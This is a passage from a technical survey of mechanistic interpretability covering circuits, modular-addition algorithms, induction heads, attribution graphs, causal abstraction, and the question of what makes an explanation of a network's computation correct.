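In 2022, Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should show less superposition than ordinary ones. These models run only some of their parts on each input, so they could give a rare feature its own neurons without running those neurons every time. Shi and colleagues surveyed the literature four years later and found no direct test of this prediction, although many large language models now use this design.

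## Circuits and other accounts of how networks compute

A complete list of a network's features would still leave out how the network gets from one feature to the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, argued in *Zoom In* that researchers could read this from the weights. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features correspond to directions and are the basic units of a network, weights join features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, that is, a set of features and the weights that connect them. Barez and colleagues point to work with a similar ambition from the 1990s, before the term was used this way, which extracted the rules of small recurrent networks as finite-state automata, simple machines that step between a few fixed states.

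The 2020 examples came from InceptionV1, the image classifier with the "cat or car" neuron. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part. Another circuit detects dogs' heads. Over three layers, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The team had expected something messy and were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could find such an orderly method.

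Claims about circuits are testable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit one of its weights. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of the curve detectors by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. But the real detectors also had many small weights whose role the researchers didn't understand. And the layer after the car neuron spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, an early example of superposition. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. The researchers described their evidence that circuits recur in different networks as anecdotal.

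### Addition on a circle

The best-understood circuit is in the small network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. The network had one of each of the two kinds of layer in a transformer: an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, and a layer of ordinary neurons, which processes each position separately.

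It first places each number a on a circle at the angle wa and stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The network then combines the coordinates of the two inputs by identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

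Finally it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, start with their positions: 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 0.5² + 0.866² = 1, while 3 scores 0.866 and 8, which is opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

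With 113 hours, the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network therefore uses several circles, so that two answers close together on one are usually far apart on another. In the main example, it used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

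The evidence that the network really works this way is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in its outputs. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. If the cosines were only a convenient description, removing the rest should have raised the loss.

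Knowing the circuit also helped explain a puzzle about training. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tested how well the network did with the five frequencies alone and found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The sudden improvement came as weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when this would happen.

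### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and found that similar networks seemed to use a different one. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which an attention layer can do. The researchers trained networks on a 59-hour clock with the attention held constant. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but they averaged the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

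On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees, half a radius from the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30 degrees, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 2, and in general the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. Doubling the angle does this, since twice 30 and twice 210 degrees are both 60 degrees on the circle. ReLU neurons can double it approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

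|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, is 0.5 for 9 and 5, so the right answer scores half as much as under the Clock. For 9 and 3, which lie opposite each other, the distance is zero, so every answer scores the same. No two hours are exactly opposite on a 59-hour clock, but sums of nearly opposite numbers are still unreliable, and extra circles compensate for this. When cut down to one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention, cut down to three circles, got every sum right.

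When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%. As they increased the attention strength, networks switched from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern. Many networks fitted neither description. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had clean circles by the team's strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

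This was evidence against the idea that a task and its data determine the circuit. In two later papers, overlapping groups of researchers, based mainly at McGill University, argue that the two algorithms differ less than they seemed to. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat both as versions of one scheme modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, you can identify a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. A network can't use exact remainders when the number of hours is prime. But each neuron is active for a group of numbers that includes the right answer, and the groups for different frequencies share few other numbers, so the network can find the answer where they overlap.

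The scheme leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the clock has n hours and the network picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a margin of one tenth on a clock with 113 hours, and six are enough on one with 1,130. The number needed grows only as the logarithm of n, the number of hours. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on clocks ranging over several orders of magnitude in size, and the number of frequencies the networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. They state that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs are an exception, because these learn every available frequency, about n/2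 of them.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared the two supposed algorithms across hundreds of trained networks and re-examined models that Zhong and colleagues had released. The inputs to the first layer of neurons formed a filled disc in both types of network, which is what averaging would produce. The Clock would produce a circle instead. The researchers concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the original account was wrong about the middle step. Its claims about the circles, the few frequencies and the cosines in the output would still hold, since all the rival accounts share them.

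None of this explains why training produces waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives part of the explanation for two-layer networks. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. A frequency that starts out larger and better aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others, until it dominates the neuron. Neurons dominated by the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network adds up their outputs. The main proofs assume small starting weights and neurons that square their summed inputs, but the same patterns appeared in experiments with ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that an earlier derivation presupposed that waves were relevant by writing the weights as waves from the start. It tries to derive the waves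 from the statistics of the training examples instead.

### Induction heads

The induction head is the nearest thing to a circuit that recurs across language models. It continues patterns that have already occurred in a text. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. Suppose a text mentions Harry Potter and, some pages later, "Harry" again. A head in an early layer has copied to each position the identity of the word before it, so the position of "Potter" now carries the information that "Harry" came just before. At the second "Harry", a head in a later layer, the induction head, matches that information and raises the score of "Potter" as the next word. Because the induction head relies on matching, it can also continue sequences that never occurred in the training data.

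In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. In models with two or more layers, the heads appeared during a short period early in training. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, which the team measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. One-layer models showed no such jump, as expected, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models showed the jump too.

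That is a good result for a mechanistic account, since it identified what a model lacked and what would happen if someone supplied it. The claim that induction heads account for most of what models learn from their context is less secure. Deleting the heads gave direct evidence for it only in small models made of attention layers alone. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability to learn from context improved. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared twelve language models on tasks defined by a few examples in the prompt. Performance depended mainly on a different set of heads, which carry a representation of the task, and more so in larger models. Many of these heads had started out as induction heads in training.

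### Tracing circuits in a large model

Polysemantic neurons make poor units for a circuit in large models. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, including Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, published a method that uses learned features instead. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the layers of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of all the later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers replaced the neurons with these features, added correction terms for whatever the features missed, and held the attention patterns at their observed values. With those patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and corrections. Drawing the largest contributions as arrows gives an "attribution graph" of how the model reached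 its answer.

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in a different rhyme.

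The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are the successes. Without its correction terms, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends to particular tokens, and determining where to attend is most of what an induction head does. Each graph covers only one prompt. A researcher who has worked out the Dallas example can make a reasonable guess about how the model handles a similar prompt about Chicago, but would have to trace another graph to check.

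Arithmetic allows a comparison with the toy networks. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate the approximate size of the sum and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The second calculation is addition on a clock with ten hours. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found in 2025 that three open language models represent numbers on a helix, with circular components of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and argued that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm. But in 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in some of the same models as a "bag of heuristics", with many neurons that each respond to a narrow range of operands or results. Periodic representations seem to carry over from the toy networks to language models, but it is less clear that the algorithm does.

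In a later Anthropic study, from October 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined in more depth how Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in activation space, and attention heads rotate that curve relative to a similar one for the line width to estimate how much room is left. Sparse features had split the curve into many overlapping pieces, and the researchers understood the algorithm only after putting the pieces back together.

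### Networks with fewer connections

Circuits might be easier to read in networks with fewer nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

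One task is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. The researchers could only partly explain more complicated behaviour, such as keeping track of a variable's type.

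In the accompanying technical paper, Leo Gao and colleagues report that the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Setting more of the weights to zero made a model of fixed size easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

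One of the circuits tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a long enough list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Few explanations in this field have exposed an error that nobody had been looking for. But sparse training produces new networks that people can explain, and a dense network may do the same task differently. OpenAI lists extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as future work.

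### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights of an existing network. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It represents the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which should be one mechanism. The components must be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights, and minimal, meaning that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each must also be simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction, and a matrix of higher rank combines several such operations.

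A layer might store the capitals of countries and the birthdays of composers. A single component containing all the weights would be faithful but not simple. Two components, one for capitals and one for birthdays, would be simpler, and finding the capital of France would need only the first. Whether each capital should have its own component depends on how the method weighs minimality against simplicity, so the criteria reduce but don't remove the arbitrariness seen with sparse autoencoders. They do provide a stricter check, because any part of the weights that the components leave out shows up as an error.

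On Elhage and colleagues' toy model, the method recovered one component for each feature. It was expensive, since every component was as large as the whole network, and sensitive to its settings. The stochastic version, published later in 2025, uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each term has rank one. For an input x, a second network estimates the importance gᵢ(x) of each piece, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between gᵢ(x) and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece with importance 0 must therefore be removable in whole or in part, alone or along with others, without affecting the result. A separate penalty keeps the importances low.

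This is a demanding definition of what it means for part of a network to be inactive, and it worked well on toy models with known answers. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the method to transformers in November 2025. It recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model with an induction head, and in GPT-2 small it found pieces that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball. A few recognisable pieces are still far from a full decomposition, even of a model from 2019. The toy results show that the criteria can pick out the right mechanisms, but researchers could check this only because they already knew the mechanisms, which they don't for a large model.

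### How much a layer can compute

All these methods look for the computations that a particular network performs. A few theorists have asked what a network of a given size could compute if its features share neurons. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues studied a layer that must compute "both A and B" for every pair of m features. If few features are active at once and small errors are acceptable, about m^(2/3) neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, that is roughly 100 neurons.

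The basic construction connects each neuron to a random selection of the features and sets its threshold so that it responds only when at least two of them are active. A later layer computes whether A and B are both active by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons will also respond when A and B are not both active, for example when A is active along with some third feature, but this is rare if the selections are small enough, so the average stays close to zero. No individual neuron represents "A and B" or anything else a person would want to name.

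Errors would build up over many such layers, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that correct them. A network of width d can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, which is around a million when d is 10,000. Adler and Shavit's upper limit, of the order of d²/log d, is roughly ten million at the same width. Both figures ignore constants, and the gap between them is fairly small for this kind of theory.

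These results are theorems with stated assumptions, which are rare in interpretability. They also give anyone tracing circuits reason for caution, because a network could compute a great deal with neurons that make no sense individually. But the theorems are about what a network could do with some choice of weights. Experiments on small trained networks conflict, so it is still unclear how often gradient descent finds such weights.

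### Solved cases and a small theory

Most of this work is a collection of solved cases and some methods for solving more. The car detector, the Dallas graph and the quotation-mark circuit are explanations of particular computations, and understanding one helps little with the next. The claim that networks consist of circuits doesn't unify them much. Any network is a graph of weighted connections, so the claim has content only if the circuits are small, understandable subgraphs. Researchers in Anthropic's study did not get a satisfying account for about three-quarters of their prompts.

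Induction heads do better on generality and prediction but not on derivation, because researchers found the mechanism by inspecting trained models. Modular addition comes closest to having a theory. One scheme covers several architectures and correctly predicted how the number of frequencies grows. Its proponents state where it fails, and other researchers have derived part of it from the learning rule. But mathematicians had fully understood modular addition for two centuries before anyone trained a network on it, and nobody has a comparable description of what it takes to continue a paragraph of English.

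Even within arithmetic, researchers were slow to extend the account from addition to multiplication. When they analysed networks that multiply on a clock, they found all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of waves. On a clock with a prime number of hours, one can multiply nonzero numbers by adding exponents. With seven hours, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The fourth power is 4 and the fifth is 5, so to multiply 4 by 5 one adds the exponents to get 9, which is equivalent to 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The third power of 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Reordering the numbers by their exponents revealed a few clean frequencies in the network for 113 hours, just as for addition. This link between multiplication and addition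 is standard textbook material, but the explanation came three years after Nanda and colleagues published the circuit for addition.

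## What makes an explanation of a network correct

Researchers have revised their explanations of how networks add and multiply in clock arithmetic. They agreed on the measurements but disagreed about which description of them was correct, and the usual tests didn't settle the disagreement.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about how the network computes them. For example, a program can add three numbers by computing x + y and then adding z, or by computing y + z and then adding x, and the answer is the same for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They argue that a network has one ideal explanation of how it handles a given range of inputs, and that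 researchers therefore have something definite to look for.

A general theory requires that, at least roughly, only one explanation of each network passes the tests. If thousands of explanations passed for every network, a researcher with a favourite law could always choose one that fits the law, and would find it confirmed everywhere.

### Swapping activations

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests intermediate steps by interfering with the network and the proposed algorithm in the same way and comparing the results. For example, a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, might first compute an intermediate variable S = x + y and then add z. To test this hypothesis, researchers also need to guess where the network stores S, such as in a particular group of neurons.

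They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of those neurons. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations and let the computation continue. In the algorithm, the corresponding swap replaces S = 3 with S = 9, so the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it has passed one trial. This procedure is called an interchange intervention.

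These numbers come from the 2021 paper, but they don't distinguish between rival hypotheses. The swap gives 12 whether the neurons store x + y, y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (10 + 2). With (4, 6, 9) in place of (4, 5, 6), the answer is 13 if the neurons store x + y, 16 if y + z and 15 if x + z. The network has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs to try. For larger tasks, researchers test a random sample of pairs. They report the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree, known as the interchange intervention accuracy.

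An algorithm that passes for every pair and every intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. Run gives the value of every variable after the intervention. The map τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In the example with (4, 6, 9), i overwrites a group of neurons, ω(i) sets S to 10, and both sides end with 13. For the equation to hold, running the network and then translating its activations must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

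An interchange intervention is a stricter test than fitting a probe, which can find information that the network never uses. The intervention succeeds only if changing the activations changes the network's answer.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues used pairs of artificial sentences with several quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The task was to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on BERT, an early Google language model, got 88% of the hardest test set right, and an older type of network got 46%. The interventions showed that the BERT network had partly adopted the tree-shaped logical procedure used to label the data, and the weaker network had not. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to adding three numbers, this time in a version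 of GPT-2 trained on the task. The paper sets out five hypotheses about what a layer holds: the three separate numbers, one of the three possible partial sums and the remaining number, or the total. It assumes from the start that such a hypothesis may be only partly right.

A variable in a trained network rarely has its own group of neurons, for the same reasons that neurons are polysemantic. Researchers usually have to rotate the activation space first, using gradient descent to find a rotation that makes the swaps work. In one test task, a network is given two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. No group of neurons corresponded to "the first pair matches", but after a rotation, part of the space did. Many of the field's experiments are special cases of this framework. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists deleting components, replacing activations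 and steering a model by adding a direction among them. A weakness in the definition therefore affects much of the field.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense. They chose networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be broken into simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

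They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 labellings, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different placements in total.

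As the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one labelled circuit. These are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues had to skip the larger circuits. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

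Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. If two subnetworks can each compute XOR alone, both facts are true of the network, and a full explanation would mention the redundancy. XOR is also an unusually simple task. It has only four combinations of inputs, so apart from some noise added to the inputs, a label for a neuron has to fit only four cases. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to about four, then showed no clear further change. So richer behaviour seems to reduce the number of possible explanations. But nobody has shown that it leaves only one explanation for a language model, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

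They consider several solutions. One is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one explanation, and a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to reject a quite different algorithm. A stricter use of causal abstraction would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify, by experiment, whatever it leaves out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several unrelated tests. Or they could stop requiring that there be only one correct explanation, and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network.

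Many philosophers of science would find the last option natural. Williams and colleagues object to the search for "the One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and the most useful level depends on the purpose. This is a good answer to worries about how sparse autoencoders split features. It doesn't resolve the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of description the same. A neuron can compute "and" under one of their explanations and "or" under another, as if one biologist said that an organ filters blood and another said that the same organ pumps blood.

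### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction requires a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, but its definition doesn't limit how complicated the map may be. In practice researchers have mostly used rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction, in the form researchers normally test, of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

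1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in their order.
5. The network solves the task.

All of these are plausible. The second holds almost certainly for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding, and the third seems to hold in practice for language models. Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign them whatever value the algorithm would have had at that point. After a swap, the map can also give activations that lead to the required answer. For example, an absurd way to add three numbers is to compute 2ˣ × 3ʸ × 5ᶻ, factorise the result and add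 up the exponents. If any map is allowed, a network that adds correctly and has enough layers implements this algorithm too.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task in which one of two people in a text gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana. With flexible maps, the interventions matched a simple algorithm for the task perfectly, even in models with random weights. The researchers also found alignments for the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network can do the task. The untrained models only kept different inputs distinct, and the map had learned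 to do the rest of the computation.

Rotations gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, with 410 million weights, they reached near-perfect agreement only late in training, about when the model became good at the task. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations reveal the algorithm the model really uses, while flexible maps produce one that it doesn't, but they say they can't justify this formally. Even with rotations, agreement was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Researchers who allow only rotations have also assumed the linear representation hypothesis, so they can't use the result as evidence for it. The hypothesis is known to fail in at least one case. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's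 length. As of 2025, nobody had found a comparable nonlinear variable in a large language model.

A better solution is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues base their 2025 reply to the theorem on this kind of test. They compare the theorem to an old argument in philosophy that, on a loose definition of "implements", almost any object implements almost any program. John Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives perfect control over it, but deny that this alone makes a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map, or after further training. For instance, a network that has learned to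 compare a price with two limits in dollars should use the same internal variables when the price is in lira. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

Testing an explanation on new cases makes correctness depend partly on prediction, as it does in other sciences, and rules out maps that have only memorised their examples. The test doesn't distinguish between two explanations that predict equally well. It also leaves open how different the new cases must be. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on unseen sentences as long as the names were familiar, so a researcher who tested only such sentences would have reported success.

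### Explanations that shorten proofs

Another standard for explanations is proof, which doesn't depend on choosing test cases. Someone who understands how a network works should need less effort to prove that it works than to try every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by the length of the proof it makes possible and the accuracy that the proof guarantees.

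Their networks are tiny transformers with one attention head and no layers of ordinary neurons. Each receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The team could establish this without understanding how the networks work, by running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. That takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

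In these networks, the attention head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest gets most of the attention, and the head then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Using parts of this explanation, Gross and colleagues showed that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence and one other. The worst of these cases limit how badly the network can do on the rest. The resulting proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70%.

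The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete, and the proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained part could do. A mistaken explanation can therefore make the guarantee useless but not false, which is an unusual advantage. Interpretability researchers more often delete the unexplained part, or replace it with an average, and check that the network still works. This tests typical cases and may miss rare failures.

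The same property makes the method hard to scale. Networks contain a lot of small, unexplained variation that appears random. Most of it cancels out in normal operation, but a proof has to allow for the worst case in each component, and these worst cases add up. Even in these networks, a cruder way of bounding the error from one component cut a guarantee from 63% to about 0.0003%. These networks have one layer, while a large language model has dozens. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is available for naming the largest number but which nobody has for answering a medical question well.

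Still, the standard can separate rival explanations. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to three explanations of how small networks carry out group operations, their own and those of two earlier teams. They derived useful guarantees for many of the networks from their own explanation, but could derive none from either of the earlier two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as promising because the method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and more precise explanations lead to tighter guarantees.

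### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on a standard, they would still have to find the explanation that meets it. Méloux and colleagues could list every subnetwork only because their networks were so small. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Explaining a network that size would require a method that doesn't check every subset, if one exists.

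*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, defines a range of problems about circuits in simple layered networks, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output. Many of these problems are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless some widely believed conjectures in computer science are false. Under the same conjectures, many also have no fast method that is guaranteed to come close to the best answer. Some less demanding problems are tractable. Méloux and colleagues take the intractable problems as a sign that interpretability may have fundamental limits.

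Finding circuits may be easier in practice than these hardness results suggest. The results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every network, but the networks where a method fails may look nothing like the ones that training produces. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of just three neurons is intractable in the same sense, yet people now routinely train networks with billions of weights. Because a fast method for finding circuits can't come with a general guarantee, researchers still need other evidence that its answers are good. *Reliable interpretability requires integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts* proposes to study how hard the typical case is by combining experiments with a finer analysis of which properties of a problem make it hard. If the difficulty came from a property that trained networks lack,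 it would matter little in practice.

The difficulty also depends on what researchers are looking for. The XOR network had many perfect circuits, so finding one was easy. Finding the smallest one, or showing that there is no other, is much harder, and researchers seem to need a result of this kind to claim that they have found the network's algorithm.

### Virtues and standards

Since no single test is sufficient, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by several virtues, drawing on four traditions in the philosophy of science. In the Bayesian tradition, a good explanation makes the evidence probable. Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories include simplicity and breadth. In a third tradition, explanations should involve general laws. The physicist David Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details and still account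 for the facts.

Deutsch's criterion fits the failures above well. Any of the 45,543 labelled circuits in the XOR network is easy to vary, because so many others work equally well. An alignment that depends on an unrestricted map is even easier to vary, because the map would have fitted any other algorithm for the task. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies are hard to vary, because the network needs all of them.

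The virtues can also conflict, and the framework doesn't specify how to weigh one against another. One of Gross and colleagues' proofs guarantees 95% accuracy. Another guarantees only 70% but is about sixteen times shorter, and the mathematics doesn't determine which reflects the better explanation. Breadth may be a better guide than simplicity here. One XOR network has thousands of equally good explanations, but far fewer of them might also describe the next hundred networks trained on the same task. Méloux and colleagues counted explanations one network at a time, so their results don't show how many would apply more broadly.

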